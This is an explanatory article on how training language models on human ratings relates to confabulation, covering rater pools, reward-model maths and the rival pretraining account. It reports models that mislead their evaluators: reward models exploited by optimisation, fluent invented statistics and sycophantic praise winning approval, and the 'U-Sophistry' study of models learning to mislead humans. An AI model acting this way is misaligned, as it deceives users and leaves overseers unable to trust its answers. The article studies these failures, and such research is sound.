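# Lay raters, expert raters and confabulation in language models trained on human feedback

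## How models are trained on human ratings, and who the raters are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce answers that people rate highly. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Many of these raters cannot tell whether an answer is true. Researchers disagree about whether training on approval teaches models to invent things with confidence, and whether using different raters would make models more truthful.

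*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces instructions that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote for its raters. In one example, a cat owner who has just brought home a dog asks how to introduce the two. One sample answer includes the claims that 70% of owners with several pets have problems of this kind, and that veterinary professionals have developed a technique that always works, which is to feed the animals right next to each other at every meal. The instructions warn raters that the statistic is made up and the advice is incorrect. A vet would immediately reject the answer, but the owner has little reason to doubt it, since it includes a statistic, an appeal to professionals and a step to try that evening.

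### What counts as confabulation

A confabulation is a specific, fluent and false statement presented as if it were known. Much of the literature calls this hallucination, and some authors prefer fabrication. Usage varies enough to make results hard to compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses "hallucination" only for information a model adds when its answer should come entirely from supplied text, as in a summary. This definition excludes an invented biography given in reply to an open question.

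An honest mistake, unlike a confabulation, has a source that one could in principle trace. For example, a model may give an outdated population figure or repeat a misconception found on thousands of web pages. The figure of 70% of pet owners has no such source. The two kinds of error can look the same, and a test that only counts wrong answers won't distinguish them.

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's belief even when the belief is false. It can occur only when the user has already revealed a belief, and the dog owner had expressed no view about feeding times. Sycophancy and confabulation can occur together, for instance when a model invents a study to support what the user has just asserted.

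Deliberate deception is a stronger charge than either, because it requires that the model in some sense represents the truth and outputs something else in order to mislead. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is whether a model's output matches what it "believes", from truthfulness, which is whether its output matches the world. They measured only truthfulness because they had no way to read beliefs from a large neural network. The definition of confabulation also relies only on what can be observed, since "as if known" describes how the statement sounds and assumes nothing about a state of mind.

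### How the training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large amount of text. A model at this stage continues the text it is given and has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of both his terms, then stopped.

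Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers, again word by word. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its earlier GPT-3, contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the training set came to about 13,000 prompts. (A prompt is whatever the user types.)

The developers then collect preferences. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a comparison for every possible pair of answers, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. Lambert's case for comparisons, in *Preference Data*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plainly true of tone or clarity, but less obviously true of a citation in a field the rater has never studied, where recognising the real one may take as much knowledge as supplying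 it. A preference is also only relative. Lambert points out that every answer shown may be wrong, and the rater's choice is still recorded as the preferred one.

From these choices the developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

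Here P is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer with a reward one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one with a reward two points higher has an 88% chance. The formula follows from assuming that every answer has a positive strength and that its chance of being chosen is its share of the pair's combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r gives the sigmoid. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

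The formula has no term for truth, which can enter the rewards only through the raters' choices or the general knowledge the reward model brings from its own pretraining. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated at predicting crowdworkers' choices, in that its score differences matched the rate at which they chose one answer over another. But the same work also included a test that Anthropic had written by hand, in which someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other claims to have done the search and fluently explains the Electoral College, but says that it has 270 electors and that 250 votes are needed to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward model strongly favoured the second answer. In each of its three most confident errors on the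 test, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

The three errors are limited evidence against the reward model, which chose correctly in 86% of the test's comparisons, above the mean human score of 75%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the hand-written falsehoods were unlike anything in its training data, which contained only model-generated text.

In the last stage the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The starting point is the base policy, meaning the model as it stands before this optimisation, and usually after supervised fine-tuning. Training maximises

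E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the base policy. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, an average over prompts and over the answers that π gives to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities that π gives to answers have moved from those of π₀. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The symbol β stands for optimisation pressure. A large β shrinks the penalty for moving away, and the model chases reward harder.

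Many papers use β for the inverse quantity and multiply the divergence by it, so a larger value means a weaker push. Ouyang and colleagues and Lambert both do this. InstructGPT's setting of 0.02 in their notation corresponds to a β of 50 in the formula above.

The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer its probability under the base policy multiplied by e^(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reward model scores an invented answer one point above an honest "I don't know". At β = 2, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the invented answer against the honest one by e², or about 7.4. If the honest answer scores one point higher instead, the odds shift in its favour by the same factor. Real training only approximates this solution, but the outcome still depends on which answer the reward model scores higher and how strongly the developers optimise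 for that score.

Developers have a reason to limit how far they optimise a language model against a reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, and then optimised a language model against the first while scoring its answers with the second. The two reward models gave similar scores for about 150,000 training samples. After that the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit the first model's quirks. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative since 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs of answers, but it solves the same optimisation problem and depends on the same choices by raters.

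### The raters on record

Here, a lay rater is someone with no special knowledge of the question being judged, and an expert rater is someone who knows its field. Whether a rater is lay or expert depends on the question, so a historian with a doctorate is a lay rater of advice on drug doses.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them on their agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how answers should be ranked, the quality of their replies to sensitive prompts, and their own account of which groups' sensitivities they could recognise. The soft cut-off for agreement was 75%. None of these criteria directly tested factual knowledge, though agreement on rankings may have partly reflected it. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, more than half had an undergraduate degree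 as their highest qualification and over a third had a master's. Most were young, and many were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

OpenAI changed its instructions to contractors about truthfulness between training and evaluation. When they produced the training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed that order and defined a truthful output as one that is accurate and does not mislead. Even then, a contractor could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. The reward model learned from the training data, so the order that put helpfulness first shaped InstructGPT. OpenAI also told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the researchers suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. InstructGPT invented material in closed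 tasks about half as often as GPT-3.

The contractors were generally told to skip questions beyond their expertise. They sometimes used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they did not speak, so outside tools were not banned entirely. The skipping rule depends on raters noticing that a question is beyond their expertise. They may not notice this when a response contains a made-up statistic about household pets, because the subject does not seem to require a specialist. Because of cost, only one contractor labelled most comparisons, so there was usually no second rater to catch a falsehood the first had missed.

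Anthropic filtered its raters more lightly than OpenAI did. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a "Master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked closely at the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They hired others on Upwork after similar light vetting. They dropped nobody for disagreeing with the researchers, and average agreement between researchers and crowdworkers was about 63%, which they describe as poor. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, interprets the contrast with OpenAI as a difference in purpose, with OpenAI wanting raters who would extend its researchers' judgement to new cases and Anthropic wanting independent evidence from a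 crowd.

Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful", listed made-up facts, websites and statistics among the most common faults, and asked them to fact-check specific claims and be very suspicious of every web link. A later message to the regular workers suggested that they count confident inaccuracy as a kind of harm. These raters could look things up and were supposed to, but the researchers did not expect them to do much of it. Workers often preferred answers containing links that led nowhere, which they could have discovered by clicking. Pay may be part of the explanation. Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data and were paid by the task, so they earned nothing extra for time spent checking claims. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement encouraged quicker conversations.

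No laboratory hired the raters in two further pools. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The voters are self-selected, and they decide what "better" means and whether to check anything before voting.

Products collect user votes in much the same way. A chatbot may show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside each answer, or occasionally offer two answers and ask which the user prefers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce an example of such a choice from ChatGPT and presume that the user's vote will train a future reward model. But Lambert says this depends on the application, since a company may use the votes only to compare models. A vote can also carry little information, as when ChatGPT offered Lambert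 two answers with very similar content. Product users receive no training in how to judge truth, and they can look things up only on their own time.

The pools also differ in whether raters write the prompts they judge. OpenAI's customers wrote about four fifths of the prompts in InstructGPT's preference data, and contractors judged the answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers, Arena's voters and product users all judge replies to their own prompts. Lambert records a doubt, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers, because a rater who has revealed an opinion in the prompt may reward the answer that flatters it. People also often ask factual questions because they do not know the answer, so they judge the replies as lay raters.

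### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Human preferences are now one of several training signals. The largest addition is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. No rater is involved, and a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is fluent. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024 that Lambert helped to build, was trained on about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, relied much more on verifiable rewards, but its final stage combined them with reward models trained on preferences, to cover general requests that a program cannot check.

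Training methods have since become more elaborate. In 2026, several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, train specialist models for different fields and then train a single model to learn from all of them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Using many specialists makes it hard to trace a behavior of the final model to any particular group of raters.

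Language models now do some of the comparing of answers that human raters did, a method called AI feedback. Sometimes the model applies written principles, a variant that Anthropic introduced as constitutional AI. AI feedback costs much less than human labour, and Coyne notes that early studies found it worked about as well on benchmarks, or better. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

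The human data that remains comes largely from professional workforces, which laboratories hire through data companies. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The early batches serve partly to settle the instructions. "Professional" here means that rating is the person's job, so someone who grades chemistry answers may not be a chemist. But there are signs of demand for specialists. Buyers must book workers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and people now spend much of their effort on writing prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

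The developers of the most complex models, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not released full details of their training. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) that comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent public collections of such data are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers of 2022 are still the main sources for a detailed description of who rated a major laboratory's model and what the laboratory told the raters about truth, and both describe models that their makers have long since replaced.

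## The view that lay approval rewards confident invention

One view is that training on lay raters' approval teaches models to invent answers and state them confidently. Lay raters cannot check most of the claims they read, so they judge an answer by how it sounds. The reward model learns from their choices to score confident-sounding answers highly, and optimisation then makes the language model more likely to produce them. This can happen even if nobody prefers falsehood to truth, as long as raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance and cannot tell when the confident answer is false.

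### The case as its holders make it

Diogo Almeida, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, states this view bluntly. He also worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, and now runs TypeSafe, which builds models for use inside other software. In a conference talk transcribed in AI Engineer's *What's next after RLHF?* (2026), he told software engineers that "no matter how wrong the models are, they will look right". In reply to a question, he said that pretraining was not the problem. He considers pretrained models very intelligent and blames how developers draw that intelligence out. He called hallucination "intrinsic" to optimising for human preference.

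His reason is that a reward model can easily punish doubt, because it is, in his words, "very easy to see when the model is not confident", but it cannot detect a fluent error as easily. A model that does not know the answer therefore scores better if it gives a definite answer than if it expresses doubt.

Almeida's example in the talk is a social media post by someone who sent ChatGPT a file of fart sound effects and asked what it thought of their music. ChatGPT promised a straight, honest reaction and praised the recording's eerie atmosphere. The reply fits sycophancy at least as well as confabulation, since the user had already called the recording music.

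Almeida has a commercial interest in the argument. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (September 2026), he described existing chat models as optimised for responses "that human raters prefer" and launched Jev, a model that writes no text. Jev chooses among answers that a programmer has defined in advance and attaches a probability to each. He advertises it as unable to hallucinate, which is true only in the sense that it cannot make up an answer outside the list, though it can still choose the wrong one. Almeida's years at OpenAI make his diagnosis worth taking seriously, but in the talk he neither measures invention nor derives the asymmetry.

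Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, state the argument more carefully, as a hypothesis about three quantities. The first is correctness, which developers want. Establishing it usually takes specialists with no time limit, which costs too much for training at scale. The second is the rating an individual person gives, typically under time pressure. The third is the score from the reward model, which developers optimise in training. The reward model imitates human ratings because asking a person about every answer during training would also cost too much.

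A lay rater may have to judge an answer about a medieval war that contains a dozen names, dates and figures, each of which takes time to look up. An invention can be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because there may be no page that contradicts it. A search for a treaty that never existed finds nothing, but so does a search for many real treaties that nobody has written about online. Wen and colleagues argue that raters in this position rely on shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive or long, or that agree with the user.

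Even careful raters can reward confident invention. Suppose a model's confident answers are right four times in five. A rater who cannot tell which are right has good reason to choose the confident answer over "I don't know" every time, since it will usually be more useful. The reward model then learns to score answering above abstaining, even in the fifth of cases where the answer is wrong.

If lay raters approve of confident inventions, the reward model has little besides its own pretraining to correct for that. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Karpathy complained that it measures what looks good to people, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. The reward model may also learn which tone raters prefer more easily than it learns facts. Nearly every comparison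 includes some evidence about whether raters like assertive answers, while a particular fact, such as the date of a siege, helps to predict their choices on very few prompts.

Optimisation can then go wrong in two ways. A model may exploit quirks of the reward model alone, producing text that scores well but that any person would reject. Or it may exploit a weakness that the reward model has learned from people, in which case people approve the answer too. Wen and colleagues regard this second failure as much worse and call it "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for unintended. It is harder for a model to reach, because during training the model receives only the reward model's scores, not people's judgements. Their experiments on reading comprehension and programming support the hypothesis that it occurs.

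The argument holds even if the total number of errors falls. In an interview about Jev, published in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *对话Jev创始人：RLHF走了大弯路，下一个时代不会属于Claude Code* (2026), Almeida remarked that people easily notice outright errors but have trouble finding small deviations that look right. Raters who catch only the obvious errors will train a model to stop making those. For example, a model might make ten errors in a hundred answers, seven of them obvious. If training removes those seven, the model becomes more accurate, but raters accept the three errors that remain, and users have less warning when the model is wrong.

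The view also predicts that a model trained on raters' choices will invent obscure history more freely than well-known history. Most raters would object to a false account of Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo, but few would object to one of a minor siege in the fourteenth century. Finding this pattern would not confirm the view, however, because obscure events also appear less often in pretraining data, so the model knows less about them whoever rates its answers. Better evidence would come from subjects where the gaps in raters' knowledge differ from the gaps in the model's.

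### When optimisation strengthens a fault

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply a derivation for the last two steps of the argument, although they wrote it for agreement with a user's false belief. They start from the optimal policy described earlier, which in symbols is

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of the weight e^(β·r) over the base policy's answers to the prompt.

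Now let g be a score that marks some behavior, equal to 1 when an answer shows it and 0 when it does not. The average of g over a policy's answers is then the rate at which the behavior occurs. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes this rate by

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

where E_β is an average over the trained policy's answers, E₀ an average over the base policy's, and Cov₀ the covariance under the base policy. The covariance is positive when answers that show the behavior tend to have larger weights than answers that do not. The proof is short. By the formula for the optimal policy, E_β[g] equals E₀[g · e^(β·r)] / Z. Z is itself E₀[e^(β·r)], so subtracting E₀[g] leaves

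(E₀[g · e^(β·r)] − E₀[g] · E₀[e^(β·r)]) / Z

and the expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance.

Shapira and colleagues state the theorem for "any bounded measurable g", which in practice means any score that stays within fixed limits. They use g to mark agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, and they set aside errors that arise without such a signal, which would include an invented biography in reply to a neutral question. Applying the theorem to invention therefore extends their work. The proof still holds, but their measurements do not cover invention, because they looked for reward gaps only between agreeing and correcting answers.

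The result becomes easier to read when every answer either shows the behavior or does not. Let p₁ be the share of the base policy's answers that invent and p₀ the share that do not. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights, e^(β·r), in the two groups. Then

change in the rate of invention = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training increases invention exactly when inventing answers have a larger average weight than other answers. In terms of odds, training multiplies the odds of invention by m₁ / m₀. The factor p₁ · p₀ is largest when the base policy invents half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the base policy comes close to always or never inventing.

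When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is approximately

β · p₁ · p₀ · (reward gap)

The reward gap is the average reward of answers with invented content minus the average reward of other answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the gap is positive, any amount of optimisation up to some level makes invention more common. If the gap is negative, light optimisation makes invention rarer.

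Under heavier optimisation, the average reward can mislead because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers much more weight. Suppose every abstention scores 0, nine in ten inventions score −1, and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 4. The average invention scores −0.5, so the reward gap is negative and light optimisation reduces invention. But once β passes about 0.3, the persuasive inventions gain more probability than the others lose, and invention rises above its starting level. A developer who tested only light optimisation would wrongly conclude that heavy optimisation also reduces invention.

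A similar result holds for best-of-N selection, in which developers leave the base policy unchanged, draw N answers from it, and return the one with the highest reward. Suppose that the base policy invents an answer 40% of the time and otherwise abstains, and that every invention outscores every abstention. With four drafts, the system returns an abstention only if all four are abstentions, so it returns an invention 87% of the time. If abstentions outscore inventions instead, the figure falls to about 3%. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter because selection depends only on which answer ranks higher.

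The reward gap depends in turn on raters' preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one answer's reward minus another's equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that they prefer it. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of raters preferring the answer that shows the behavior, taken over all pairs in which only one answer does. Comparisons between two inventions, or between two abstentions, do not affect that sign. This result assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they fit it badly, a bias among raters guarantees a reward gap in the same direction only if the bias is large compared with the misfit.

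### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A model faces a question it cannot answer. Its base policy makes up an answer 40% of the time and replies "I don't know" the other 60%. Lay raters who compare the two replies prefer the made-up answer in 70% of cases, while specialists in the subject prefer it in 10%.

If specialists judge a share s of the comparisons, the invention wins with probability

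0.7 · (1 − s) + 0.1 · s = 0.7 − 0.6s

This equals one half when s is 1/3. Below that share of specialists, the reward gap is positive and training encourages invention, while above it training discourages invention.

With no specialists, the odds that the invention wins are 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3, and the reward gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The base policy's odds of inventing are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 7/3 and gives 14/9, which is a rate of 61%. At β = 3 it multiplies them by 7/3 three times over, and the rate reaches 89%. The same calculation for other shares of specialists gives:

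| Share of comparisons judged by specialists | Invention wins | Reward gap | Rate of invention at β = 1 | Rate of invention at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 61% | 89% |
| 1/4 | 55% | 0.20 | 45% | 55% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 40% | −0.41 | 31% | 16% |
| All | 10% | −2.20 | 7% | 0.1% |

Heavier optimisation reduces invention when half the raters are specialists and increases it when a quarter are. The stronger the optimisation, the larger the change in either direction, and the more the tipping point matters. InstructGPT's setting corresponds to a β of about 50. At that value, even the small gap in the second row would push invention to almost 100% if training reached the exact optimum. Training does not reach it, so the table is not a forecast.

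Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop a behavior from increasing, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from every answer that shows it. In the example with no specialists, the penalty would be 0.85, the size of the reward gap, and would return invention to its original 40%. To apply it, developers would need a detector for inventions, built from knowledge that the lay raters did not have.

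### Where the argument is open to doubt

Almeida's word "intrinsic" is too strong, because optimising for human preference increases invention if raters prefer it and reduces invention if they do not. Instructions can change what raters prefer, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests. The AI Engineer page that carries Almeida's talk includes a similar objection, that InstructGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3. Scale AI (2022), reporting a conversation with Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's lead author, likewise describes hallucination as reduced but still a problem, particularly when a question rests on a false premise. None of this refutes the weaker claim that raters who cannot check facts leave room for persuasive errors, but that claim needs evidence about which answers actual raters prefer.

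The figure of one third in the example refers to specialists in the subject of the question, so hiring experts may not be enough to reach it, because specialists catch errors mainly in their own field. Suppose every rater specializes in one of ten fields, the questions are spread evenly across those fields, and the developer assigns them at random. Only a tenth of the comparisons then reach a specialist in the subject. If the specialists judge like lay raters everywhere else, the invention wins 64% of the time, and its rate rises to 54% at β = 1 and 79% at β = 3. Even a workforce made up entirely of experts would therefore train the model to invent. Experts may be more cautious than other people outside their own field, which would reduce this effect. Under the assumptions above, though, a developer gains more from sending each question to a specialist in its subject than from hiring people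 with better qualifications.

Public votes and product feedback don't allow this matching, because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, since a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will favor an answer that repeats it. The problem with invention is simpler, because people who ask factual questions are mostly lay raters of the answers, and s is probably close to zero.

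The argument also assumes that invention earns more reward whenever raters prefer it in most comparisons, which is not always true. The reward gap depends on an average of log-odds, which become very large when one answer almost always loses, so a few inventions that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh a mild preference for invention elsewhere. Suppose raters compare an invention with an abstention in each of ten pairs. They choose the invention 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is blatant. Across all the comparisons they prefer inventions 54% of the time, yet the average of the log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward gap is slightly negative and light optimisation would reduce invention.

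This helps less with the errors that matter most to the argument, because the averaging runs over pairs of answers and every rater's choice within a pair counts the same. The vote of a specialist who is certain that a date is false counts only as much as that of a lay rater who slightly prefers the smoother sentence. Strong objections carry extra weight only when most of the pair's raters share them, and then the error was probably obvious. An invention that only specialists can recognise still wins its comparisons if most of the raters are lay.

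Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparison data and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. A real reward model must generalise from limited data, and it is hard to say whether this would increase or reduce confabulation. If historians reject invented sieges, the model might learn to score unsupported detail lower in general, which would also discourage invention in answers about medicine. Or it might learn only that raters of history questions dislike a certain style. The example treats each question separately, so it cannot show either effect.

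Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the base policy is confident in its knowledge, because p₁ · p₀ is then close to zero. A model that has learned the date of Waterloo will seldom produce a false one for raters to reward. But this protection weakens as β increases. If the base policy invents 1% of the time and all the raters are lay, the rate in the example rises to only 2% at β = 1 but to 11% at β = 3.

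At the other extreme, a base policy that invents answers 99% of the time can hardly get worse, but it also has little chance to improve. Two answers drawn from it at random will include one invention and one abstention only about 2% of the time, so raters rarely have an honest answer to choose. Even if half the raters are specialists and the reward model learns the raters' preferences perfectly, optimisation at β = 3 lowers the rate only to 97%. Raters did not cause this much invention, and choosing better ones would do little to remove it unless the developer first taught the model to abstain.

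## The view that invention comes from pretraining, imitation and test scoring

According to a rival account, models learn to invent before any rater compares their answers. Pretraining leaves gaps in their knowledge, which they fill with plausible text, and supervised fine-tuning teaches them to answer confidently despite those gaps. Later training fails to remove the habit because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. On this view, raters are at most a minor cause, and reinforcement learning could be part of the solution.

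### What a model cannot learn from text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods. A model trained on enough text seldom misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model cannot work out a person's birthday from other people's if it was missing from the training text.

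Their proof compares producing true statements with the apparently easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text, all of them true, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A classifier has to sort them. Any language model can serve as this classifier: if there are E plausible falsehoods, it accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

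rate of false output ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly the model matches its training text.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model must produce that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the classifier's test mixture, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there. When the classifier rejects a truth, the model gives that truth a probability of at most 1/E, so all the rejected truths together make up at most V/E of the model's output. But a model that matches its training text must give low-probability statements about as large a share of its output as the text gives to those truths, and falsehoods make up the rest of that share.

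Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when δ is small, meaning that statements above the threshold of 1/E make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. This differs from calibration in the sense of stated confidence matching accuracy. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would match human writing very poorly.

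For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the bound gives a simple estimate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things met only once. If 20% of the statements so far have been one-offs, about 20% of the next ones will concern people the text has not yet covered. A model that matches the text will make statements about such people at the same rate, with no basis for choosing among 365 dates. By contrast, capital cities appear many times in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

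The exact theorem subtracts corrections that depend on the number of possible answers and the amount of training data. If δ is zero, these corrections lower the 20% by about two percentage points with a hundred million training examples, and by about twelve with a million. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that later experiments largely confirm the link between one-off facts and errors.

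Models have often invented references, and this kind of confabulation, one of the best known, does not fit this estimate. A published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's website and other articles' reference lists, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. This is plausible, but it is a separate explanation and doesn't predict how many references a model will invent.

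Some researchers go further and call hallucination mathematically inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong on at least one question. But they count any answer that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, even "I don't know". Their proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which doesn't mean that every model must invent answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects inevitability because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues likewise limit their bound to models that still match their training text, and later training can change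 how closely a model matches it.

### Imitating people who know more

Supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain, but it can also teach it to guess. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) describes how this happens. A person who writes an example answer draws on knowledge that isn't in the prompt. The model learns to write as that person does, and where it lacks the knowledge, it in effect guesses the missing facts and continues as confidently as if it had them, with no sign in the output that it has guessed.

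OpenAI (2022) gave the same explanation in the note that launched ChatGPT. It listed three reasons why plausible but false answers were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer, and supervised training misled the model "because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", not on what the human demonstrator knows. OpenAI also credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful output.

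John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, developed the point in a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". A model that saw this fact in pretraining learns to give answers it has already learned. Suppose another question asks for the name of the film about Han Solo, and the model never saw the answer, *Solo*, in pretraining. Although the answer is correct, the example trains the model to produce a title without having learned the right one. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, since the larger model has learned more facts.

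If this view is right, experts can reduce invention when they compare answers but may increase it when they write example answers. When comparing, they can reject invented claims that lay raters would miss. But the examples they write may be full of facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, which would train it to make claims it has no basis for. A model trained on demonstrations written by historians, for example, could invent more historical claims.

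Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affected PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short questions, such as where a given town is located. To find out which answers the model already knew, they had it answer each question 170 times, with varying example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on separate questions.

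The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the peak of performance on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had barely reduced accuracy. After 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised the whole dataset, they had reduced it a great deal. The accuracy of a copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, the copy's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. In a regression across all the datasets, learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the dataset lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, while learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7. Unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that the training data did not include.

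This supports a somewhat different claim from Schulman's. The comparison copies answered every question, so their falling accuracy shows that they got familiar facts wrong more often, not that they became more willing to answer without knowing.

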